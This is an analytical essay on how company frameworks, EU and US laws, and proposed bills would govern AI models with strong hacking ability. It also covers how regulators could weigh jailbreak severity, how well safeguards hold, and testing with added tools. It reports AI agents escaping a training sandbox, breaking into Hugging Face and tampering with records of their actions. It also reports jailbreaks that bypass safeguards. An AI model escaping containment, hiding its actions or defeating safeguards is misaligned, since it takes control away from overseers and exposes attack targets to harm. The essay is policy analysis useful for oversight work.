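OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but leadership can decide without it. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may consult outsiders, but they have no vote.

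The framework also allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change to its own safeguards and judge that weakening them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's. GLM-5.3 might already be such a model, since it can build complete exploits and simple tricks got past its safeguards most of the time. These conditions limit how far competition can lower safeguards, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether they were met.

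OpenAI has been adding to these rules since the summer. In September it wrote that it was working on a framework to set out which safety documents it wants developers to produce before they continue a frontier training run. 日本時事新聞 reports that the measures OpenAI published in November cover research, internal use and public release separately. These newer rules would have more effect on accidents in training, because a model's sandbox can fail before anyone has classified the model.

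### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its cyber threshold at the point where a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Skill at finding or exploiting flaws therefore matters only as evidence of how much damage attackers could do with the model. This threshold is closer to what people care about than OpenAI's test, but it is harder to measure because it requires estimating how many extra attacks a working exploit would lead to and how many of those defenders would stop.

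Once a model crosses the threshold, Google must protect its weights more strictly and prepare a safety case, which one of the company's own governance bodies reviews before general release. Google extended this review to large-scale internal use for models that could automate AI research, but not for models with dangerous hacking ability. It could therefore use such a hacking model widely inside the company without that review, unless the model could also automate AI research.

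Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures ready for them. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to keep that promise alone. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Time reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

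Anthropic's reason, which it repeated in June, was that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace of development. That is a fair argument about one company's influence. But outsiders will find it hard to rely on a promise that applies only while the company is ahead, because Anthropic judges both whether it is ahead and how great the danger is.

The revision mattered less for hacking than for other dangers, because Anthropic had no written rule that made hacking ability a reason to stop, either before or after the change. Before February, the policy's binding thresholds covered the automation of AI research and weapons such as biological ones, while cyber operations were on a list of abilities that needed further study. In April, Anthropic's leaders chose to withhold Mythos Preview, the model that started this debate, and the company said the policy had not required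 this.

### The European Union

The European Union has the strongest legal power now in force. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" since August 2025. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict its availability. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, the same figure PauseAI uses.

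The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to withdraw or recall a model. It could in principle have removed Fable 5 from the European market, much as the June export-control order did worldwide, but through a procedure designed for AI models. However, the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the training run from which an agent escaped in September.

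A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. It lists cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and mentions automated vulnerability discovery as one way a model could add to that risk. The code is more explicit about finding flaws than any other rule discussed here, but it treats this as a route to large attacks and not as a danger in itself.

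A signatory must decide whether each risk is acceptable. If one is not, the signatory may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced that risk. The code therefore covers development, which the Commission's own powers mostly do not, but the developer makes the first decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with the EU and California rules, has a section on making this decision and sets out risk tiers for cyber offence. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has not made the code's commitment on unacceptable risks, though the Act still applies to it.

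### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. Officials can fine a company that breaks these rules, but the law does not let them stop a release or a training run.

SB 53 covers hacking through its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack on that scale qualifies if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight". Amodei's imagined botnet would clearly count. On a plain reading, an equally damaging attack would not count under that heading if a criminal directed the model throughout, although people who want restricted access worry mainly about criminals.

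Most of the incidents that SB 53 requires companies to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in caused none of these. OpenAI might still have had to report it, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents did tamper with records of their actions, but lawyers could dispute whether that met this test. The law covers internal use better, because large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use.

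New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York has already opened registration. OpenAI announced its September escape five days after it happened. If California's and New York's laws had counted the escape as an incident, a report made that day would have met California's deadline but missed New York's 72-hour deadline.

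The bill the New York legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban. Among the three state laws, only this ban would have blocked a release.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit doesn't stop anything by itself, but it could make company frameworks more reliable because an outsider would check whether the company's account of its safety work was true.

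Companies have reasons to prefer one national rule to many state ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes a June blueprint in which OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", meaning Congress would write these three state laws into federal law. If Congress copied them unchanged, it would create a national system of reports and audits that still lacked the power to order a stop.

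### The June executive order and its testing framework

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary testing. President Trump's executive order of early June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, led to a framework for testing frontier models. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #179 Part 2* that the White House had sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by late July. The framework was officially voluntary, but he described it as mandatory in practice.

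The June export-control order gives his view some support, because a company that refuses a test knows that officials have another way to take its model off the market. But a voluntary framework leaves it unclear what test result would make them do so, and Anthropic took 18 days in June to find out. When reporters asked Altman in July, he was open to mandatory tests before release but said the "right version matters a lot".

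### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two bipartisan bills introduced in July would give the government stronger powers. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and Jay Obernolte of California, would turn much of the California and New York approach into federal law. Companies would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents, and disclose the risks of models they use internally. The bill would also create an emergency power to order a shutdown and a licensing scheme for companies with very large revenues and AI spending.

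Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the whole bill, found two weaknesses in it. First, the bill does not require companies to keep catastrophic risk below any particular level, so a company could report a serious danger and continue. Second, enforcement would depend on one official, an under secretary of commerce for AI security. Because the bill would permanently bar states from enforcing their own rules, nobody else could act if that official chose not to. The second weakness is particularly serious for a shutdown power, which is useful only if someone is prepared to use it quickly.

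The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Ted Lieu of California and Nathaniel Moran of Texas want large providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers, on request or in a crisis. Lieu described two kinds of case: a model that escapes its guardrails, as happened at Hugging Face, and a model whose guardrails are too weak, for which he cited Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both involve hacking, but the grounds for stopping a model are a loss of control or a failed safeguard, as in the stops of 2026, rather than the ability to hack.

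The largest fine would be about $20 million a day. If this fine had applied and Anthropic had kept its models on sale throughout the 18 days of the June order, it would have paid at most $360 million. Mowshowitz thinks a leading company could afford that, so the bill would depend on courts ordering compliance or on the government using other powers. He also points out that the bill covers models based on revenue they have already earned, so a new model would be exempt on its first day on sale. Congress could easily fix that by counting the whole company's revenue.

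The bill covers only models that a company runs for its customers, and it doesn't restrict training. The exemption for open-weight models would be hard to fix because nobody can switch off downloaded copies.

Congress had not enacted either bill by early December, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Two other proposals would go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would treat the ability to hack past restrictions as a reason to ban a model, and Amodei's principles for a law would let the government block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

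### The White House accord

On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the name Trump now prefers for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team will test that monitoring, an independent outsider will test it again, and a board committee will receive all the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

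Under the accord, cybersecurity is among the risks to monitor, and companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. The accord fits the summer's break-ins better than most of the laws do, because it applies during training and covers what models do as well as what they can do. But it sets no threshold at which a company must stop, and no penalty. Even if every layer worked, the board would only learn that something was wrong and would then have to decide for itself what to do.

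Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it does not rule out later laws. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The independent auditor is the most useful part, provided that auditors publish their findings or someone outside the company can act on them.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

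Britain wants an international agreement on AI before it writes its own law. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a Manchester Compact covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

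Burnham's stated worry was that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. The proposed compact could cover software flaws through its disclosure of risks and incidents, and Britain could contribute AISI's tests to the independent checks. But countries have not yet agreed on a text, so the compact has no triggers and nobody to enforce it. A parliamentary committee called in September for a British AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

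### What the rules cover and what they miss

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Role of hacking ability | Who decides | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | In use; revision promised | High and Critical thresholds, based mainly on exploiting flaws | OpenAI's chief executive; board can reverse | Halt to development |
| Google DeepMind's framework | In use | One threshold, based on added harm from attacks | Google | Blocked release |
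| Anthropic's scaling policy | Revised February 2026 | No binding cyber threshold before the revision | Anthropic | Conditional delay |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Part of systemic risk | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in use | Cyber offence, including automated discovery of flaws | Developer first, then AI Office | No further development, release or use until the risk is acceptable |
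| California SB 53 | In force | Attacks without human oversight, if catastrophic | Developer reports; state can seek fines | Report and fine |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Through safety frameworks and incident reports | Developer reports; state can fine | Report and fine |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other state laws | Developer, checked by auditors from 2028 | Report and audit |
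| June executive order | In effect; testing framework in draft by July | A subject for government tests | Companies agree to testing | Test before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Not enacted | Through catastrophic-risk rules | Commerce Department official | Emergency shutdown |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not enacted | Indirect, through escapes and weak guardrails | Government request, or company in a crisis | Shutdown of a hosted model |
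| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | A risk to monitor; models should not hack | Company boards | Internal repair |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

The largest gap is between what companies have promised and what governments can order. Only two rules in use, OpenAI's framework and the European code, could stop training because a model is good at hacking, and in both the developer makes the first judgement. A company can also change its own rule, as Anthropic did in February. Of the public bodies covered here, only the European Commission has a standing power to remove a model, and it can act only on models that are on the market or about to be.

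Internal use falls into that gap. Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public knew about it. Under the state laws, a developer in the same position would have to give officials at most a summary of the risks. The FRONTIER Act would require similar reports nationally. If OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical and kept it only for its own staff, no law in the table would have let an official stop the staff from using it.

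The incident rules also have high thresholds because lawmakers wrote them with catastrophes in mind. But the break-ins of 2026 did little lasting damage and mattered mainly as warnings. A rule requiring companies to report any unauthorised access to an outside system would have covered nearly all of these break-ins, including Google's, which stayed out of the news for months.

Few of the rules specify conditions for ending a halt. The Commission can recall a model, but the Act doesn't list what the developer must show about hacking to put it back on the market. OpenAI's framework does have such a condition, but the company can meet it partly by writing a document.

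Rules that apply only to large models and large companies can also miss small models combined with other software. Riegler and colleagues built a pipeline of ordinary security tools around a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer. The pipeline found all nine flaws they had planted in a test program. Without the hand-made parts, the model could not trigger any of the flaws, though it identified the right line of code for two. The researchers conclude that whoever assembles the surrounding software should have a duty to assess what the whole system can do, and current law does not clearly cover that person.

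The experiment doesn't show that small models are as dangerous as Astra, because the researchers had planted the flaws and the hand-made parts performed most of the task. It is better evidence that test results depend on the tools a model is given. A regulator may find a model harmless by testing it without the tools an attacker would add, or attribute the tools' abilities to the model by testing it with elaborate ones. Any threshold based on finding or exploiting flaws has to specify whether it applies to the model alone or to the model with added tools.

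## How a regulator could weigh a capability that both threatens and protects

Any rule based on hacking ability has to specify how to measure that ability. A regulator could look at the model's absolute skill, what it adds to tools that anyone can already get, how well its safeguards hold, whether it makes people safer overall, or what it can do when someone combines it with other software. In April 2026 all five measures counted against selling Mythos Preview to everyone, but two months later their results for Fable 5 conflicted.

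### Absolute level

An absolute level is a fixed standard of skill, such as building working exploits for hardened systems without human help. Testers switch off a model's safeguards, give the model hard tasks and compare the results with the standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that company frameworks use such thresholds to decide when to add safeguards.

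The US government seems to have used a looser version in June. An administration official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) did not consider other companies' models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. It is hard to say whether GPT-5.5 meets this bar, because the answer depends on the test. It scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert exercises but far lower on CAISI's exploit-building test.

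The main problem with judging a model by its absolute level of capability is that this doesn't show what a restriction would achieve. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, now performs about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Restricting an equally capable American model would keep it from some defenders, while criminals could still use Kimi.

### What the model adds to public tools

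A model's added ability is what an attacker can do with it but not with public tools. To measure this added ability, testers give the model and the best public alternatives the same task, time and help, then compare the results.

Anthropic proposed a scale of this kind on 2 July, just after the government lifted the June order. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale rates a jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), using four factors:

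- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. But if the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and gives the jailbreak a 0, however broad or well known it is. Riegler and colleagues explain that the gain is zero when a public tool gets an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with equivalent supporting software and no extra expert help.

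Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes the extremes of Anthropic's jailbreak ratings. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack gets a 4. A prompt that produces a textbook example of SQL injection, a common attack on website databases, gets a 0. Anthropic also gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been severe, but it would get a 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

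Adding the scores can produce odd results. A secret, narrow technique that gives experts a powerful new attack may score lower than a well-known, broad one that helps novices a little. Anthropic partly deals with this by letting assessors raise a level, for instance when a jailbreak reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software, but never lower it.

The more serious problem is that the baseline changes as new models are released. Suppose two companies sell models that the same trick can turn into equally good hacking tools. Each company's jailbreak scores 0 because the other company's model does as well. Repairing only one model would not hinder attackers, but repairing both would. Similarly, if each new release adds 10% to what the public can already do, no single release looks serious, but after ten of them attackers can do 2.6 times as much. A regulator could reduce both problems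 by comparing new models with the tools available on a fixed earlier date.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises two further objections. The first is that Anthropic modelled its scale on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, which the US government no longer uses to set its repair deadlines. A CVSS score leaves out whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed. Similarly, a jailbreak could get the same score in a customer-service chatbot as in an agent with access to a company's live systems. The second objection is that people are unlikely to trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. The Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in November, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, but the Forum is also an industry body.

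*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, suggests that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess how serious it is. One of its four criteria is whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task that an agent carries out alone, which partly addresses the first objection. Depending on the assessment, the response would range from a patch to cutting off public access.

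### How well the safeguards hold

Another approach is to accept that a model is dangerous without its safeguards and measure how hard those safeguards are to defeat. The tester records how much time and money it takes to get harmful help, and how often the model refuses legitimate work.

Safeguards differ greatly between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research group FAR.AI, reports a July test of four models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) gave models 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave help it should have refused 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the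 time, and the best two did so less than 1% of the time.

The main weakness of this measure is that a good result can become outdated without any change to the model. In January Anthropic reported that its defences had withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. The next month AISI developed a much stronger way of searching for jailbreaks, and in April it needed only six hours to find a universal one for GPT-5.5, according to CNAS. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. A regulator therefore has to decide how much effort a jailbreak should take, since it can't insist on zero jailbreaks, and test again when attackers get better.

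Strict safeguards also hurt defenders. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's threat research group, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models hamper security teams during live incidents, while attackers work without such limits. Oathout and colleagues therefore count refusing a legitimate request as a failure too.

### Net effect on security

The net effect is the harm a model prevents minus the harm it causes. This is closest to what a regulator wants to know, but measuring it requires the most data: which flaws defenders repaired because of the model, whether users installed the patches, and which attacks would not have happened without it.

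Those data arrive too late for a decision about release. Mosk had six months of records on Glasswing and still couldn't tell whether attackers had lost anything. A net total also doesn't show who bears the losses. Suppose a model saves a million browser users $10 each and leads to attacks that cost ten hospitals $500,000 each. The net benefit is $5 million, but the hospitals are worse off.

Until better data exist, a regulator can make a rough judgement about each kind of task, as Anthropic does with Fable 5's safeguards. These are meant to block ransomware, which offers defenders very little, and allow patching and the investigation of attacks. Exploits are useful to both attackers and defenders, so Anthropic blocks the model from building them until the company can limit access to people it trusts. Anthropic wants to let the model find only those flaws that other models can also find.

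This last rule shows that added ability and net effect can conflict. Attackers would gain most from the flaws that no other model can find, but defenders are also least likely to find those flaws by other means. Under this rule, Fable 5 should refuse to find another flaw like OpenBSD's 27-year-old one, even for the maintainers who could repair it. Anthropic can resolve the conflict by giving those maintainers Mythos 5, but only if it can identify them.

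### The whole system

A model does more when someone connects it to other tools. The surrounding software, known as a harness, might choose which files to search, run the program and check whether it crashes. To measure the whole system, testers try different combinations of models and harnesses and report whether the model or the harness produced the result.

Riegler and colleagues did this on a small scale, using a test program of only about 550 lines with nine planted flaws. The full system found all nine, but the model could not trigger any of them without the hand-made harness. The harness searched the code for suspicious patterns, fed the program hand-written inputs and used a standard tool to detect memory errors. The inputs that the model proposed on its own contained placeholder text.

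The pattern search and the hand-written inputs accounted for seven of the nine finds. The researchers credited the model with only one find, which another part of the system had already made. They had adjusted the harness to these nine flaws over five versions, so the perfect score is weak evidence by itself. The gap between the two results is better evidence, though only about one very small model.

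Another project they cite, AgentFlow, used a much larger open-weight model and searched automatically for better harnesses. It ran on 192 graphics chips for seven days and found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser, two of which allowed an escape from its sandbox. The browser's maker confirmed all ten. Because the model was open-weight, a restriction on closed models would not have prevented this work.

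The main failure of whole-system testing is that nobody can try every harness. A developer's result therefore shows only the minimum the model can do, and an outsider with better tools may get more from it. Riegler and colleagues concede that this is the best argument for restricting access, since a company that can't tell what others will do with its model has good reason to limit who gets it.

The proposal that whoever builds a harness must test the whole system has a precedent in EU law, which already makes manufacturers responsible for the security of products they assemble from other people's parts. But under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies an AI model usually takes on its developer's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training computation, and a harness uses no training computation. The proposed duty would fall on companies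 and testers who publish or rely on capability figures, but attackers would ignore it.

### The same measures applied in April and June

The table shows what each measure implied about Mythos Preview in April and about Amazon's June report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

| Measure | When Mythos Preview could go on general sale | Response to the June report |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute level** | Not until someone moves the threshold | Suspend the model, because any gap might expose a dangerous ability |
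| **Added ability** | Once public models can do as much | No suspension, because weaker public models did the same |
| **Safeguards** | Once strong ones are ready | Repair the gap, and suspend only if the method unlocks much more |
| **Net effect** | Once defenders have repaired enough | Keep the model on sale for defenders |
| **Whole system** | Once tests with an attacker's tools support it | Try the same prompt and tools on other models first |

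A regulator judging by safeguards, added ability or net effect would have restricted Mythos Preview in April, but for different lengths of time. Judged by its safeguards, a model of this class was ready for release on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Judged by added ability, Mythos Preview was ready in May if the regulator looked at simulated networks, where GPT-5.5 had nearly caught up, but probably not until late summer if it looked at complete exploits, which GLM-5.3 could by then also build. Judged by net effect, it was still not ready in October, when Anthropic wrote that Glasswing had not reduced cyber risk enough. The whole-system test would probably also have supported a restriction in April, because Mythos Preview needed only a container and a short prompt to find serious flaws, so withholding the model withheld most of the ability.

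In June the measures supported different decisions. The government's order makes sense by absolute level, since Fable 5 shared a model with Mythos 5. But by Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything Amazon had got Fable 5 to do, which would score 0 on the draft severity scale unless an assessor used the power to raise it. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. On these accounts, suspending the model deprived defenders of a useful tool without keeping anything new from attackers.

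In June, the best guide was how much ability the model added beyond those already on sale, because officials needed to know whether a suspension would deprive attackers of anything. They could have found out by trying Amazon's prompts on those other models. The model's absolute level of ability still explains their worry, since the next bypass of such a capable model might expose much more. That was a good reason to fix the gap quickly and look for related ones.

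A regulator can use different measures for different decisions. Absolute level is the simplest to apply early, so it could determine which models need outside testing before their developers use them widely. Those tests should include the tools an attacker would add. Added ability shows whether a restriction would deny attackers anything, and safeguard tests show which version the public can have. The net effect takes longest to measure, so it could determine when a restriction ends.

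### Steps that are hard to undo

Even with good measures, a regulator will often have to decide before it has the results. It should then require more evidence for steps that nobody can reverse, and publishing a model's weights is the clearest example. A company can withdraw a closed model, but not the exploits that customers have already built with it. Anthropic limited access in April, so it could still choose whether to widen access later, which it did.

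Restrictions can also be hard to undo. The Commerce Department lifted its June order in 18 days, but a law may stay in force for years after the reasons for it have gone. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) notes that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Delay can also do permanent harm if attackers use a flaw that a better model would have found in time. A short stop with an end date is therefore easier to justify on weak evidence than a permanent ban or an open-weight release.

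### False alarms and late responses

Suppose a report like Amazon's arrives, and *p* is the probability that the danger is real. Suspending a harmless model costs F, the price of a false alarm. Leaving a dangerous one on sale costs L, the price of responding late. A suspension is the better choice if

*p* > F / (F + L).

If L is 100 and F is 20, the official should suspend the model when the danger is more than about 17% likely. An official who thinks the danger is 15% likely should leave the model on sale, because the average loss would be 15, compared with 17 from suspending it.

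Now suppose a government team can test the report in a day, during which the model is offline at a cost of 1. If the team is always right, the average cost falls from 15 to 1. If it is wrong one time in ten, the average falls only to 4.2. These numbers are invented, but they show why it can be worth keeping a choice open until the test is done. The advantage shrinks if testing is slow or if serious harm could happen within the day.

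The government and Anthropic both missed a chance to take such a step in June. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A person at Anthropic said the government had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without providing details of the threat. On 26 June, CNAS still described the severity of the jailbreak as unresolved. An agreed procedure for a one-day suspension and a shared test might have settled that question in the first weekend.

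### Building capacity before restricting

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI make a broader argument for preparing in this way. *Radical Optionality*, which they published 13 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, advises governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. It rests on four assumptions:

1. AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, within ten years.
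2. Nobody knows what abilities, benefits and dangers such AI would bring.
3. A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should start with measures that are useful however AI develops. These include company reporting on models, whistleblower protection, government testing, better pay for technical staff and stronger security for model weights. They think governments should spend almost without limit on these measures, because the cost is small compared with the stakes. The burden on companies would also be small. An abandoned US reporting rule, for example, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

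One argument for whistleblower protection uses Mythos Preview as an example. It holds that releasing a similarly capable model to the public without warning would probably have been legal but might have done significant harm. Many legal protections apply only when an employee reports a broken law, so they might not have covered someone who reported such a plan.

Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers off their list because governments could abuse them. Their example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company. But a government that lacks a suitable power may use one meant for something else, as the government did in June with export controls. A narrow power to suspend a model for a few days, with published reasons and a quick review, would be harder to abuse. It would also fit their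 preference for if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs.

### Whether waiting means acting too late

The obvious objection is that this strategy puts off restrictions until the evidence is clear, and by then they may be useless. Hacking is a hard case of the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe. The most convincing evidence that a model is dangerous would be a wave of attacks. If the model has open weights, no regulator could then take it back. The government would have learned from reports and tests that open models were catching up with Mythos 5, but those measures would not have stopped them.

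Winter and Bullock agree that delay is dangerous. They write that if governments start building capacity only once the risks are unmistakable, the "decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". But they argue that early restrictions often miss their target and then prove hard to change. A Californian bill of 2024, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, correcting the limit would have required another law.

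Bullock (2026) concedes that people confident that restrictions would do more good than harm will think the strategy does not go far enough, but argues that they should still prefer it to the status quo. That seems right, since advocates of a halt would also need inspectors and good tests.

The reply is convincing about closed models, which a prepared government could suspend in hours, but much weaker about open-weight releases and stolen weights. It also understates how long preparation takes. A government might need two years to recruit and equip a testing agency, and models could improve a great deal in that time. Until the agency is ready, the government could require a short delay and an outside test before anyone publishes the weights of a model above a set level of hacking ability. This rule would bind only developers in the government's jurisdiction, so it would not have stopped Moonshot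 unless China had adopted it too.
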